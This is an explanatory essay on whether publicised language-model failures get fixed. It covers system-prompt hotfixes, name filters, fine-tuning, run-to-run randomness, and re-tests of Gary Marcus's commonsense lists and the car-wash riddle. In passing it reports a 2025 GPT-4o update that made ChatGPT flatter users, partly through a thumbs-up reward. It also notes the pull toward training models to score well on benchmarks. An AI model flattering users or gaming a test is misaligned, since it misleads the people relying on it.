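# Do publicised failures of language models lead to fixes?

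## How failures become public and what developers can change

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A publicised failure is a mistake by a named model that outsiders can read about and usually reproduce, such as a miscounted letter, an invented crime or a pizza recipe with glue in it. When a newer model answers the same question correctly months later, some people conclude that failures of this sort are temporary, while others suspect that the company patched only the question that embarrassed it.

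Either reading can be right, depending on what the company changed, and companies can change many things besides the model. The model may also have answered correctly by chance.

### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they feed a model billions or trillions of examples. Whenever the model predicts badly, an automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. It produces a base model with broad information but no particular tendency to help anybody, because it was trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one).

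OpenAI's InstructGPT is the usual historical example of what happens next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model of this kind, and hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to users' requests. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which means training it further on a small, chosen set (about 13,000 prompts). Contractors then ranked competing answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

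Contractors preferred the output of even a small InstructGPT model to that of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where answers should have contained only information the user supplied, the rate of invented content fell from 41% to 21%. Despite this large improvement, InstructGPT still made up facts and missed false premises in requests. The training also lowered scores on several older tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss only by mixing some of the original pre-training into the last step.

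For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a human rater, because a program can check the answer. The name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the methods that developers often use in fine-tuning. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 attempts, and a rule rewards the correct ones. Training then favours each attempt according to how far it beat its group:

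advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (This example ignores DeepSeek's additional reward for correct layout.) If all 16 are wrong, no attempt beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works best on failures the model already avoids some of the time. During this training, an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek reported weaker results in writing and open-ended factual questions, where no simple rule can mark the answer.

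This matters because publicised failures differ in how easily a developer can train against them. Anyone can generate thousands of new words and count their letters automatically, but there is no similar way to check a model's biographies of private citizens for invented details.

### What a developer can change after a complaint

People who complain about "the model" are using a system, which is a model plus whatever the company has built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The company can change some of the parts around the models in a few hours.

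Developers can most quickly change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before every conversation. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on a Friday, decided by Sunday that something had gone wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night. Elon Musk's company xAI also changed the system prompt first that July, after users noticed that its Grok 4 model looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that a fix to the model itself was still "in the works".

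An instruction in a system prompt can cover a whole kind of question. Anthropic's public archive, *System Prompts*, includes a late-2024 instruction for Claude to count letters by writing a number after each one, and a warning that Claude can overlook small changes to well-known puzzles. The technical publisher O'Reilly described similar lines for the later Claude 3.7 as hotfixes for questions such as how many R's "raspberry" contains. Because the system prompt accompanies every conversation, it can also cause unexpected problems elsewhere. Outdated instructions accidentally added to the Grok chatbot on X in July 2025 altered its behaviour for 16 hours before the company disabled it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a milder case. In April 2026 the company told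 its coding assistant to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after release.

Filters can act about as fast. A filter sits outside the model and blocks certain inputs or outputs, so it tends to be narrow. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that chats later broke off whenever his name came up. A similar block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name until OpenAI lifted it and called it a glitch. Google used a milder form of filtering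 in May 2024, after its AI Overviews (generated summaries above search results) recommended glue for pizza. Among other changes, it restricted which searches produce a summary. Reporters at Fortune (2024) who searched for pizza, cheese and glue got no summary.

Search and other tools take more engineering, but once they exist, a company can switch them on for a class of questions. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered his children. By the time the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to look people up on the web and no longer repeated the story. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb objects that the wrong data may still be inside the model. This suspicion has some support, since OpenAI had explained in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according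 to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Search helps with questions about many people at once, but only when it is on and the web has the right answer.

A company can also change which model answers, and going back to an old one is fast. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to the version before the flattering update. Companies can also adjust how long a model reasons by default. Without changing the model's weights, Anthropic lowered this default in its coding assistant on March 4, 2026 to cut waiting times, then restored it on April 7 after users complained that the product had become less intelligent.

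Developers can change a released model by fine-tuning it further. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each with new training on top of the same base. Fine-tuning can remove a whole kind of failure, but it can also disturb unrelated behaviour. One update, for example, made GPT-4o more flattering. It combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reward looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery that might have caught the combined effect.

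Training a new model is the slowest change a developer can make, because it takes weeks or months of pre-training plus all the steps that follow. It affects answers to every kind of question, but so much changes at once that outsiders can rarely tell why an old failure has disappeared.

Comparing a model's answers in the app with those from its API, the interface companies sell to give other programs direct access to the model, can help locate a fix. Much of what developers add around the model in the app, such as prompts and filters, does not apply to the API. Anthropic's published prompt updates do not, and Ars Technica found that OpenAI's name filter did not either. If a question still fails through the API but succeeds in the app, the fix was probably made outside the model.

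### Why one answer proves little

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even if its developer has changed nothing. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours likely tokens. At zero, the software should always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is chosen, and every later token depends on that one.

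In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) set five models to be as repeatable as possible and ran eight tasks ten times each. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Newer models may be steadier on average. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded close to 96% of the time in each of three runs. Yet the number of valid results still differed between runs for 10 of the 43 items, which matters because a viral screenshot shows one item from one run.

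Suppose a model answers a riddle correctly 99 times in 100, and 5,000 people try it. About 50 of them get a wrong answer, and only one of them has to post it for the failure to become public. Anyone who then tries the next model, or the same model again, will almost certainly see a correct answer. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, where results picked for being extreme look more ordinary when measured again. A bad model can also look reliable by chance. One that fails a question a quarter of the time will still give ten correct answers in a row in about 6% of attempts. So one wrong answer shows that a model can fail but is only weak evidence that it usually does, and one right answer is weak evidence of a fix.

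Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect a model's answer. The Decoder tried to reproduce the Holmen story with ChatGPT and four rival chatbots and could not. It noted that nobody can rule out the influence of earlier prompts without his full chat history. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's reply that the case concerned a previous version. The failed reproduction is equally consistent with a fix, unusual earlier messages or a rare random output.

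### Routes to publicity

A viral post gives a developer one question and one answer, often as a picture, and the picture may be fake. Google reported a very large number of faked screenshots in *AI Overviews*, its account of the errors that drew attention in May 2024. It also said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before that question went viral. Google said that it does not fix queries one by one, and listed changes meant to cover many searches, such as limits on satire and forum posts. Publicity can also make an error harder to fix. Fortune noted that articles about the glue recipe were giving the search system more material for the same wrong answer.

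A critic's list of failures helps developers because it usually gives the exact wording of several questions. But the critic chose those questions because the model failed them, so the list doesn't show how often the model fails in general. A good research paper reports that rate and describes a way to produce new examples. In an audit, outsiders test the public version of a product. The developer learns how that version performs, though the auditors may keep their questions private. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A company can run it on every candidate model before release, which also makes it tempting to train models specifically to score well on it.

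Legal action is different because it concerns one specific false statement and comes with a deadline. OpenAI could fully address Hood's legal threat by filtering his name, and it had no legal reason to do more for anyone else.

Ordinary bug reports are also public when a model's weights are free to download. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 705 failures among 5,302 reports about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures, and about seven in ten causes lay in the user's software environment or settings rather than in the model. Companies that run their own models also have to work out which reports reflect real faults. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the 2026 complaints about its coding assistant from the usual ones, and its internal tests did not reproduce the faults. It later credited users who sent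 in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

### Three questions about any apparent fix

Has the published error gone? Settling that takes repeated tries, on a stated version of the product, with the original wording.

A model that now answers a published question correctly may still fail similar ones, because the fix may have covered only that question. A general fix would also let it answer new questions of the same kind. Testers can't tell which fix was made by repeating a famous example, such as the question about the letters in "strawberry" or the riddle about walking or driving to a car wash. They need to test the model on similar questions that nobody has published.

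It can be hard to tell whether publicity caused a fix. OpenAI's filter followed directly from Hood's threat, but a new model that counts letters correctly might have done so even if nobody had posted a screenshot of the error.

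## Critics' lists of failures, re-tested on later models

The best-known forecast based on old failures began with two lists from 2020, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected easy questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. He argued that training on text alone does not give a program a reliable picture of the world. Later models answered many of his questions correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded that a failure seen today will probably be gone in a year or two, while Marcus replied that the models had stopped failing only on those particular examples. Both sides re-tested the lists, each in a way that happened to favour its own case.

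### The lists of 2020

Marcus published the first list in The Gradient in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. GPT-2, then OpenAI's latest language model, continued whatever text it received, so he gave it the openings of sentences with obvious endings. In GPT-2's completions, two trophies on a table plus another came to five, and four plates with one cookie each came to 24 cookies. Someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, and someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus took these errors as a sign that researchers should consider investing in a different approach.

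GPT-3 followed within months, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI did not give Marcus access, so he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, sent their prompts to a colleague who had access. In August 2020 they published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review.

The list grouped GPT-3's failures under six headings. Under biological reasoning, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Under social reasoning, a defence lawyer finds a stain on his suit trousers but owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. Under object tracking, someone who has left clothes at the dry cleaner's asks where they are, and GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of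 clothes." The physical reasoning example involved a table too wide for a doorway. The psychological reasoning example, taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis, involved a toy top for a boy who already has one. Under non sequiturs, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ended with the founding of a cremation association.

### Alexander's re-test and what he inferred from it

In 2022 Alexander wrote that the muddled images made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, were the sort of problem that a few months of research would solve. A reader, Vitor, called this naive. Alexander defended his claim in *My Bet* (June 2022) by testing the newest version of GPT-3 on fifteen of Marcus's old prompts.

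The new model got five of the nine failures from the GPT-2 list clearly right, or seven if marked generously. It got four of the six GPT-3 failures right, and Alexander gave it half a point for the lawyer question, because in its answer the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now knew that it was inappropriate. He also tried a similar question for each failure to check whether OpenAI had corrected the published ones by hand, and reported that it had not.

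The range of five to seven comes from a difficulty in marking. GPT-2 had completed a sentence about someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, by saying they spoke fluent Spanish, and the new model did the same. Alexander thought this was a sensible guess, because Americans don't tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. Marcus and Davis had already objected to this kind of rewording in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They could get GPT-3 to call the juice mixture safe by turning the story into a multiple-choice question, but a user can't know beforehand which wording will work.

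Alexander's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Marcus presents each failure as a symptom of something that text-trained models lack and that more text will not supply.
2. Within a year or two, a later model of the same broad type answers most of the published questions correctly.
3. A question that such a model can answer did not require the missing thing.
4. So the published failures have not shown that anything is missing, although something may be.
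5. Critics will find new failures in the new model. Going by the record so far, its successors will get those right too.

Alexander acknowledges that the fourth step is weaker than it may look. He gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords. If a user said "Hello" an hour into a conversation, ELIZA would start again from the beginning. A programmer could easily fix that, but the program would still have nothing like human intelligence. Marcus might therefore be right that GPT models need a scientific revolution, even if later models no longer fail on any of his examples.

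The psychologist Steven Pinker, arguing from the other side, made the same distinction. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples avoid such blunders*, he doubted that each new GPT would avoid the errors of the last one, but added that even if it did, this would not show progress toward general intelligence. The fifth step is therefore useful to a forecaster, who can check it without first settling what intelligence is.

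Alexander described the newer model as a bigger GPT-3 and credited size with the improvement, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT. If Marcus was right, the re-test could not separate the effect of size from the effect of fine-tuning with human-written answers and human rankings.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He conceded that newer models got some of his examples right, and that the probability of a correct answer to any given example was higher for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. But he denied that anyone had solved the general problems behind the examples. He listed the six headings again (with "practical" in place of "psychological") and asked whether anyone would seriously claim that GPT-3 or its rivals had solved even one. He thought the models had become better at matching longer sequences of words but still had no model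 of the world, so it was still easy to make them fail.

He then offered Alexander a bet. If OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. He put his own forecast elsewhere: a 66% chance that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical questions, at about the standard of a ten-year-old. (He had tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73%. GPT-3 had scored 63%.)

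So the two men barely disagreed about the near future. Both expected the next model to get most of the published questions right and critics to find new ones it got wrong. Each could later say that his half of that prediction had come true.

Marcus's bet also left out how many attempts each failure takes, which would have distinguished their positions. Suppose a model gets one commonsense question in 50 wrong. Two experts who try 200 questions in a day will find about four failures, enough for an article. If its successor gets one in 200 wrong, they will still find about one in a day, although the model has become four times as reliable. Marcus thought GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" and might take three paragraphs to break instead of one. That would be a large improvement, but he would still have won his bet.

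### The whole set, run again

In 2020, Davis and Marcus published all their results, including the passes, as a supplement to their magazine article. For *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they gave 80 of the same prompts to text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 then publicly available, and marked the answers strictly.

| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
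| August 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| June 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The new model went off topic less and gave fewer bizarre answers, but its success rate had hardly moved, and a five-point difference on samples this small could easily be chance. Some answers had become worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five. In another prompt, a hotel keeper gives a walker directions to a bridge and warns that anyone who reaches Gloucester has gone too far, and the walker then arrives in Gloucester. The 2022 model told him to carry on north, whereas two of GPT-3's answers in 2020 had recognised that he had gone too far, which Marcus and Davis called one of its more impressive successes.

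Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander could not have seen either case, because he tested the new model only on questions the old one had failed. That method could reveal improvement but not decline. They added that no developer checks whether a new model keeps every old success, and that nothing in the way models learn guarantees that it will.

This is a good criticism, and their table has a problem too. In 2020 their colleague ran most prompts twice, first at temperature zero and then at 0.7, which makes the answers more random. The 2022 run used only 0.7. Marcus and Davis print every 2020 answer with its setting and mark in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, so the two years can be compared prompt by prompt. Seventy-three prompts were run on GPT-3 at both settings in 2020 and, in essentially the same wording, on the newer model in 2022. GPT-3 succeeded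 on 45 of them (62%) at temperature zero and 23 (32%) at 0.7. The newer model succeeded on 36 (49%) at 0.7.

The published figure of 45% for 2020 therefore combines results from a good setting and a bad one. Compared with the 2020 run at temperature 0.7, the newer model gained 18 questions (right where the older model was wrong) and lost 5 (the reverse). Luck alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in a hundred times. Compared with the 2020 run at temperature zero, the newer model gained 8 and lost 17, so it appears to have got worse. The first comparison is fairer because the temperature is the same, although the 2020 run at 0.7 also changed two other settings. On that comparison, the improvement was real and much larger than the "slight" one that Davis and Marcus reported. They may also have marked more strictly in 2022, because they marked an answer that repeated the prompt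 as flawed, whereas in 2020 they had forgiven such answers.

### What happens when only the failures get a second chance

A model with an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would get about 50 wrong. If a critic published those 50 failures and somebody tried them a year later on a new model with exactly the same abilities, about 25 would come out right, and half the failures would seem to have been fixed. The new model would also get about 25 of the first model's correct answers wrong, but nobody would retest those questions because only the failures were published. Running all 100 questions would give a score of about 50 both times.

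Regression to the mean therefore affects critics' lists as well as viral screenshots. It distorts a re-test more when the original answers depended more on chance. If a model always fails a certain question, it will fail again on a second try, so a later model's success is evidence of improvement. The 2020 results give a rough measure of how much chance affected the answers, because the same model answered the same prompts twice at different settings.

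| GPT-3 in 2020 succeeded at | Prompts | Newer model succeeded in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| both settings | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| one setting only | 32 | 16 (50%) |
| neither setting | 23 | 5 (22%) |

The 32 prompts in the middle behave like the coin tosses in the imaginary test. Whether a critic publishes one as a failure depends on which of two answers the critic looked at, and it then has an even chance of looking fixed two years later. The newer model succeeded on only about one in five of the prompts that GPT-3 failed at both settings.

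At least two of the six failures in the magazine article belonged to the middle group. At temperature zero, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half to get the wide table through the doorway. At 0.7 it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The lemonade story had a sensible ending at temperature zero but the cremation association at 0.7. In 2022 Alexander counted four of the six prompts as clearly solved, including these two, so changing the temperature could already have produced half of his clear successes in August 2020.

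Marcus and Davis had also screened the prompts before using their colleague's access to GPT-3. They tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped those the game handled reasonably, so every prompt on the list had already failed once. If the game and GPT-3 had been identical and perfectly consistent, GPT-3 would have failed all 157 tests, but it succeeded on 45% of them. Some of that difference must come from changes the game's makers had made, and some from variation between attempts.

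Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they dropped, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 failed at ordinary commonsense questions. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from using them to measure progress, but did so themselves in 2022. Dropping prompts matters less for comparing two later models on the same list than for estimating either model's failure rate.

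Coin tosses would give four or more successes on the six GPT-3 failures about a third of the time, so that part of Alexander's re-test is weak evidence. The GPT-2 part is stronger. Chance played a part there too, since Marcus had reported in The Gradient that answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. But he also gave GPT-2's accuracy on a small benchmark of his own as about 20.6%. If the nine prompts were about as hard as that benchmark, asking GPT-2 again would have produced about two right answers. Alexander counted at least five in his re-test, which would happen by luck about one time in 50. Marcus was right to accept that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

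A sound re-test would put every question on the original list to both the older and the newer model, including the questions the older one got right. It would ask each question perhaps ten times, at the same settings. A rise from zero right answers in ten to nine is unlikely to be luck, but a rise from five to six could easily be. The re-test would also need unpublished questions of the same kind and, ideally, a marker who doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Much of this has to be done before the company retires the older model, because nobody can collect its missing answers afterwards.

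### GPT-4 gets all fifteen right

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reader of Alexander's blog gave the model the same fifteen prompts, and it answered all of them correctly.

This re-test was also selective, since all fifteen questions were old failures, but regression to the mean cannot explain GPT-4's perfect score. A model with an even chance on each question would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 attempts, and a model with an 80% chance on each would do so only 3.5% of the time. Barring a very lucky run, GPT-4's success rate on these questions was above 80%. Its correct answers covered all six headings and included the prompts that GPT-3 had failed at every setting.

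| Heading | Published failure | GPT-3 at the other setting, 2020 | Alexander's re-test, 2022 | Full re-run, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Grape juice | Wrong | Right | Flawed | Right |
| Physical | Wide table | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Social | Bathing suit in court | Wrong | Half right | Wrong | Right |
| Object tracking | Dry cleaner's | No test | Right | Right | Right |
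| Psychological | A top for Jack | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong in one wording, right in another | Right |
| Non sequiturs | Lemonade | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The table also shows that the earlier evidence was noisy. The two 2022 tests took place within days of each other, apparently on the same model, but gave different results for the grape juice example.

The prompts may also have been in GPT-4's training data, since they had been public for between two and a half and three years. Most of the web pages that quoted them repeated the wrong answers, which would not obviously help GPT-4. But the 2020 magazine article also explained the right answers, which were that the table could be tipped on its side or have its legs taken off, and that Jack would make the giver take the top back. One person reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is encouraging,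 but the sample is very small.

The test conditions had also changed. The tester first told GPT-4 that it would be completing some prompts and should keep its answers short. GPT-3 had received only the opening of a story, without instructions, and a story about a lawyer who owns a French designer bathing suit might reasonably continue with him wearing it. Part of the improvement may be that a chat model responds to such a text as a question with a correct answer. That would still benefit users, but it is different from learning how courtrooms work.

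The reader's test also left out the earlier successes, so it couldn't have revealed another regression like the frog problem. It is good evidence that the published failures were gone, but weaker evidence that the six kinds of failure were, because it included only a few examples of each, all of them famous.

GPT-4 did not change Marcus's view. Early that year, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he had written that many individual mistakes had disappeared but the central flaw remained, and that he had not changed his own criteria. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* (2023), he called the new model clearly better than GPT-3 quantitatively but not qualitatively different. He also complained, with some justification, that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so outsiders could not explain the model's successes or predict its failures. New failures appeared immediately.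 For example, when asked for the third letter of the third word of a sentence, GPT-4 picked the wrong word.

### The argument since 2025

The original bet, between Alexander and Vitor, was about image generation. They agreed in advance on five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. A model would get ten tries at each, and Alexander would win if at least one try was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the history. The best models of June 2022 managed none of the five. Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, but outside graders accepted only one. Users of a prediction market then gave him a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023, but in January 2024 the graders accepted only two. By Alexander's own count, a Google model reached three in December 2024. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT-4o got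 all five, each on the first try, and the judge awarded him the bet.

This is a better test than the re-tests of the GPT lists, because the questions and rules were fixed before the later models existed. The original failures were also less likely to be bad luck, since each prompt was tried ten times rather than once. But allowing ten tries also makes the test lenient. A model that draws the scene correctly once in fifteen attempts would pass a prompt about half the time. Alexander later thought the graders had been right to reject the earlier models, which were partly getting things right by coincidence.

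Alexander correctly predicted that the models would improve, but he first guessed it would take a few months, and it took nearly three years. Even then, the problem was not completely solved. When he asked ChatGPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key, parts of the picture were still wrong.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but called it a stupid one. He argued that a company can train a model on any known problem, so success on prompts that had been public for three years is weak evidence of a general skill at putting parts together correctly. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Within an hour he had half a dozen failures that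 a teenager could spot. He predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Marcus's old collaborator Davis supplied better evidence, which mostly favoured Alexander. In July 2025 Davis repeated all 17 picture prompts that he had tried on ChatGPT the previous November, including those that had worked, and reported the results in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. He allowed three attempts at each, with corrections in between. ChatGPT had failed on 11 prompts in November. In the re-run it failed on four, and most of its wrong pictures were closer to the request than before. It now drew a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but not a bicycle without wheels, because it kept getting the chain wrong. The prompts were already public, so the re-run doesn't answer Marcus's point about training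 on known problems, but it does avoid the selective re-testing that Davis had objected to in 2022.

In disputes about text, too, the result has depended on which model the critic used. Early in 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of every US state, and it left some out. A critic of Marcus replied that the free version ran on a model from May 2024. He or she gave the same request to o1, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, and got all fifty states. The reply was fair, but like Alexander in 2022, Marcus's critic had retested only the failures.

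When GPT-5 came out that August, Marcus reported that it got lost in a simple chess problem and that ChatGPT still mislabelled the parts of objects in pictures, possibly because it used an older image generator. He conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". Three years after ChatGPT's launch, he still argued in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that language models' recurring problems are inherent to the technology.

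It is hard to say how well current models do under Marcus's six headings, because later tests rarely counted successes and failures on fresh questions of those kinds. The best models of late 2026 are several generations past GPT-4, and there is little reason to expect them to fail the grape juice or dry cleaner's questions. The critics' own choice of tests also suggests that simple questions became less effective. In 2020, asking how many trophies were on a table was enough to expose a failure. After 2022, according to *Reports on Informal Experiments*, an index of his work, Davis moved to maths and science problems, metre and rhyme, and pictures of bicycles. For *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (2025), he wrote new questions on subjects such as integral calculus and number theory. A critic looking for striking failures would presumably still use one-line stories if they worked reliably.

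That is only indirect evidence, and it has exceptions, such as the riddle about whether to walk or drive to the car wash. The riddle is a short practical question in plain words and would have fitted on the 2020 list. Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 also has a year left, and unless somebody counts the attempts, a model that fails one question in a thousand could still prove him right.

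## Telling a fix for one question from a fix for a whole kind

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. The question went viral within days.

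A model that later answers "drive" may take into account that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may just favour driving. The famous question alone cannot show which, so researchers have built sets of questions around it.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that sells access to many models, ran the earliest large test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) put the original question to 53 models, with no system prompt, and asked each for a choice and a reason. On a single try, 42 chose walking and 11 chose driving. He then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 33 never did, and 15 sometimes did.

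Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 was right seven times in ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times in ten.

The repeats also showed that some passes had been lucky. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar gave driving as its answer, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats, its answers used the same argument but were all that the user should walk.

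Wunderlich also had a polling company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% said drive. They chose between two buttons with little time to think, so some of the errors were probably careless. Still, anyone who takes the question as proof of a large difference between people and machines has to explain why more than a quarter of the people got it wrong.

### Why models said "walk"

Most of the wrong answers treated the question as one about distance. Jo, an independent researcher, sorted Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers to a version with the car wash 100 metres away. About 70% considered only how short the trip was, and another 20% added that walking saves fuel or helps the environment. The remaining 10% mentioned that the car would need to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

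Sonnet 4.5 had the relevant fact available but often did not use it. It failed all 20 times when asked the question alone. When Jo followed up by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. It answered correctly only 6 times in 20 when the prompt included more facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, and 17 times in 20 when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before recommending anything.

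Jo's explanation is that a model builds each answer on the text it has already written. In all 17 correct answers, Sonnet 4.5 had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, which leads naturally to driving. In the three wrong answers, it had described the task as getting the person there.

A model can pass the question in a clean test and still fail it inside a product. In a follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same short prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when Jo placed the same steps inside an interview-coaching app's system prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The order in which the model writes its recommendation and its reasoning matters too. The longer prompt included an instruction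 to lead with specifics, and one answer recommended walking before it went through the steps correctly, including the need to bring the car.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the pull of the distance more directly. They used seven models with downloadable weights, because these let a researcher read off the probability of each possible next word. They gave each model the question, made its reply begin with "Final:", and compared two probabilities:

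score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A score above zero favours walking. The team repeated this at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance, much as the coffee shop score did, but from a lower starting point. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the car wash score would have been below zero and unaffected by distance. Six of the models favoured walking at 100 metres and changed to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

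The need for the car counted as one consideration among several, and a short distance could outweigh it. The same team found a similar effect in a broader set of questions, where accuracy across 14 models rose from 70% to 84% as the researchers weakened the misleading detail, for example by moving the destination further away.

### Passing by favouring "drive"

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the exception among the seven models. It preferred driving in all six wordings of the car wash question that Li and colleagues tried, so it would have passed an ordinary test of whether a model notices that the car has to be there.

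GPT-OSS-120B's scores suggest a less flattering explanation, that it chose "drive" because it had only a slight preference for walking to begin with. For a coffee shop 10 metres away it scored +0.9, which makes "walk" about two and a half times as likely as "drive". Qwen3-32B scored +8.4, which makes "walk" more than 4,000 times as likely. Replacing the coffee shop with a car wash lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.0 and Qwen3-32B's by 3.5, so the need for the car had slightly more effect on the model that failed than on the one that passed.

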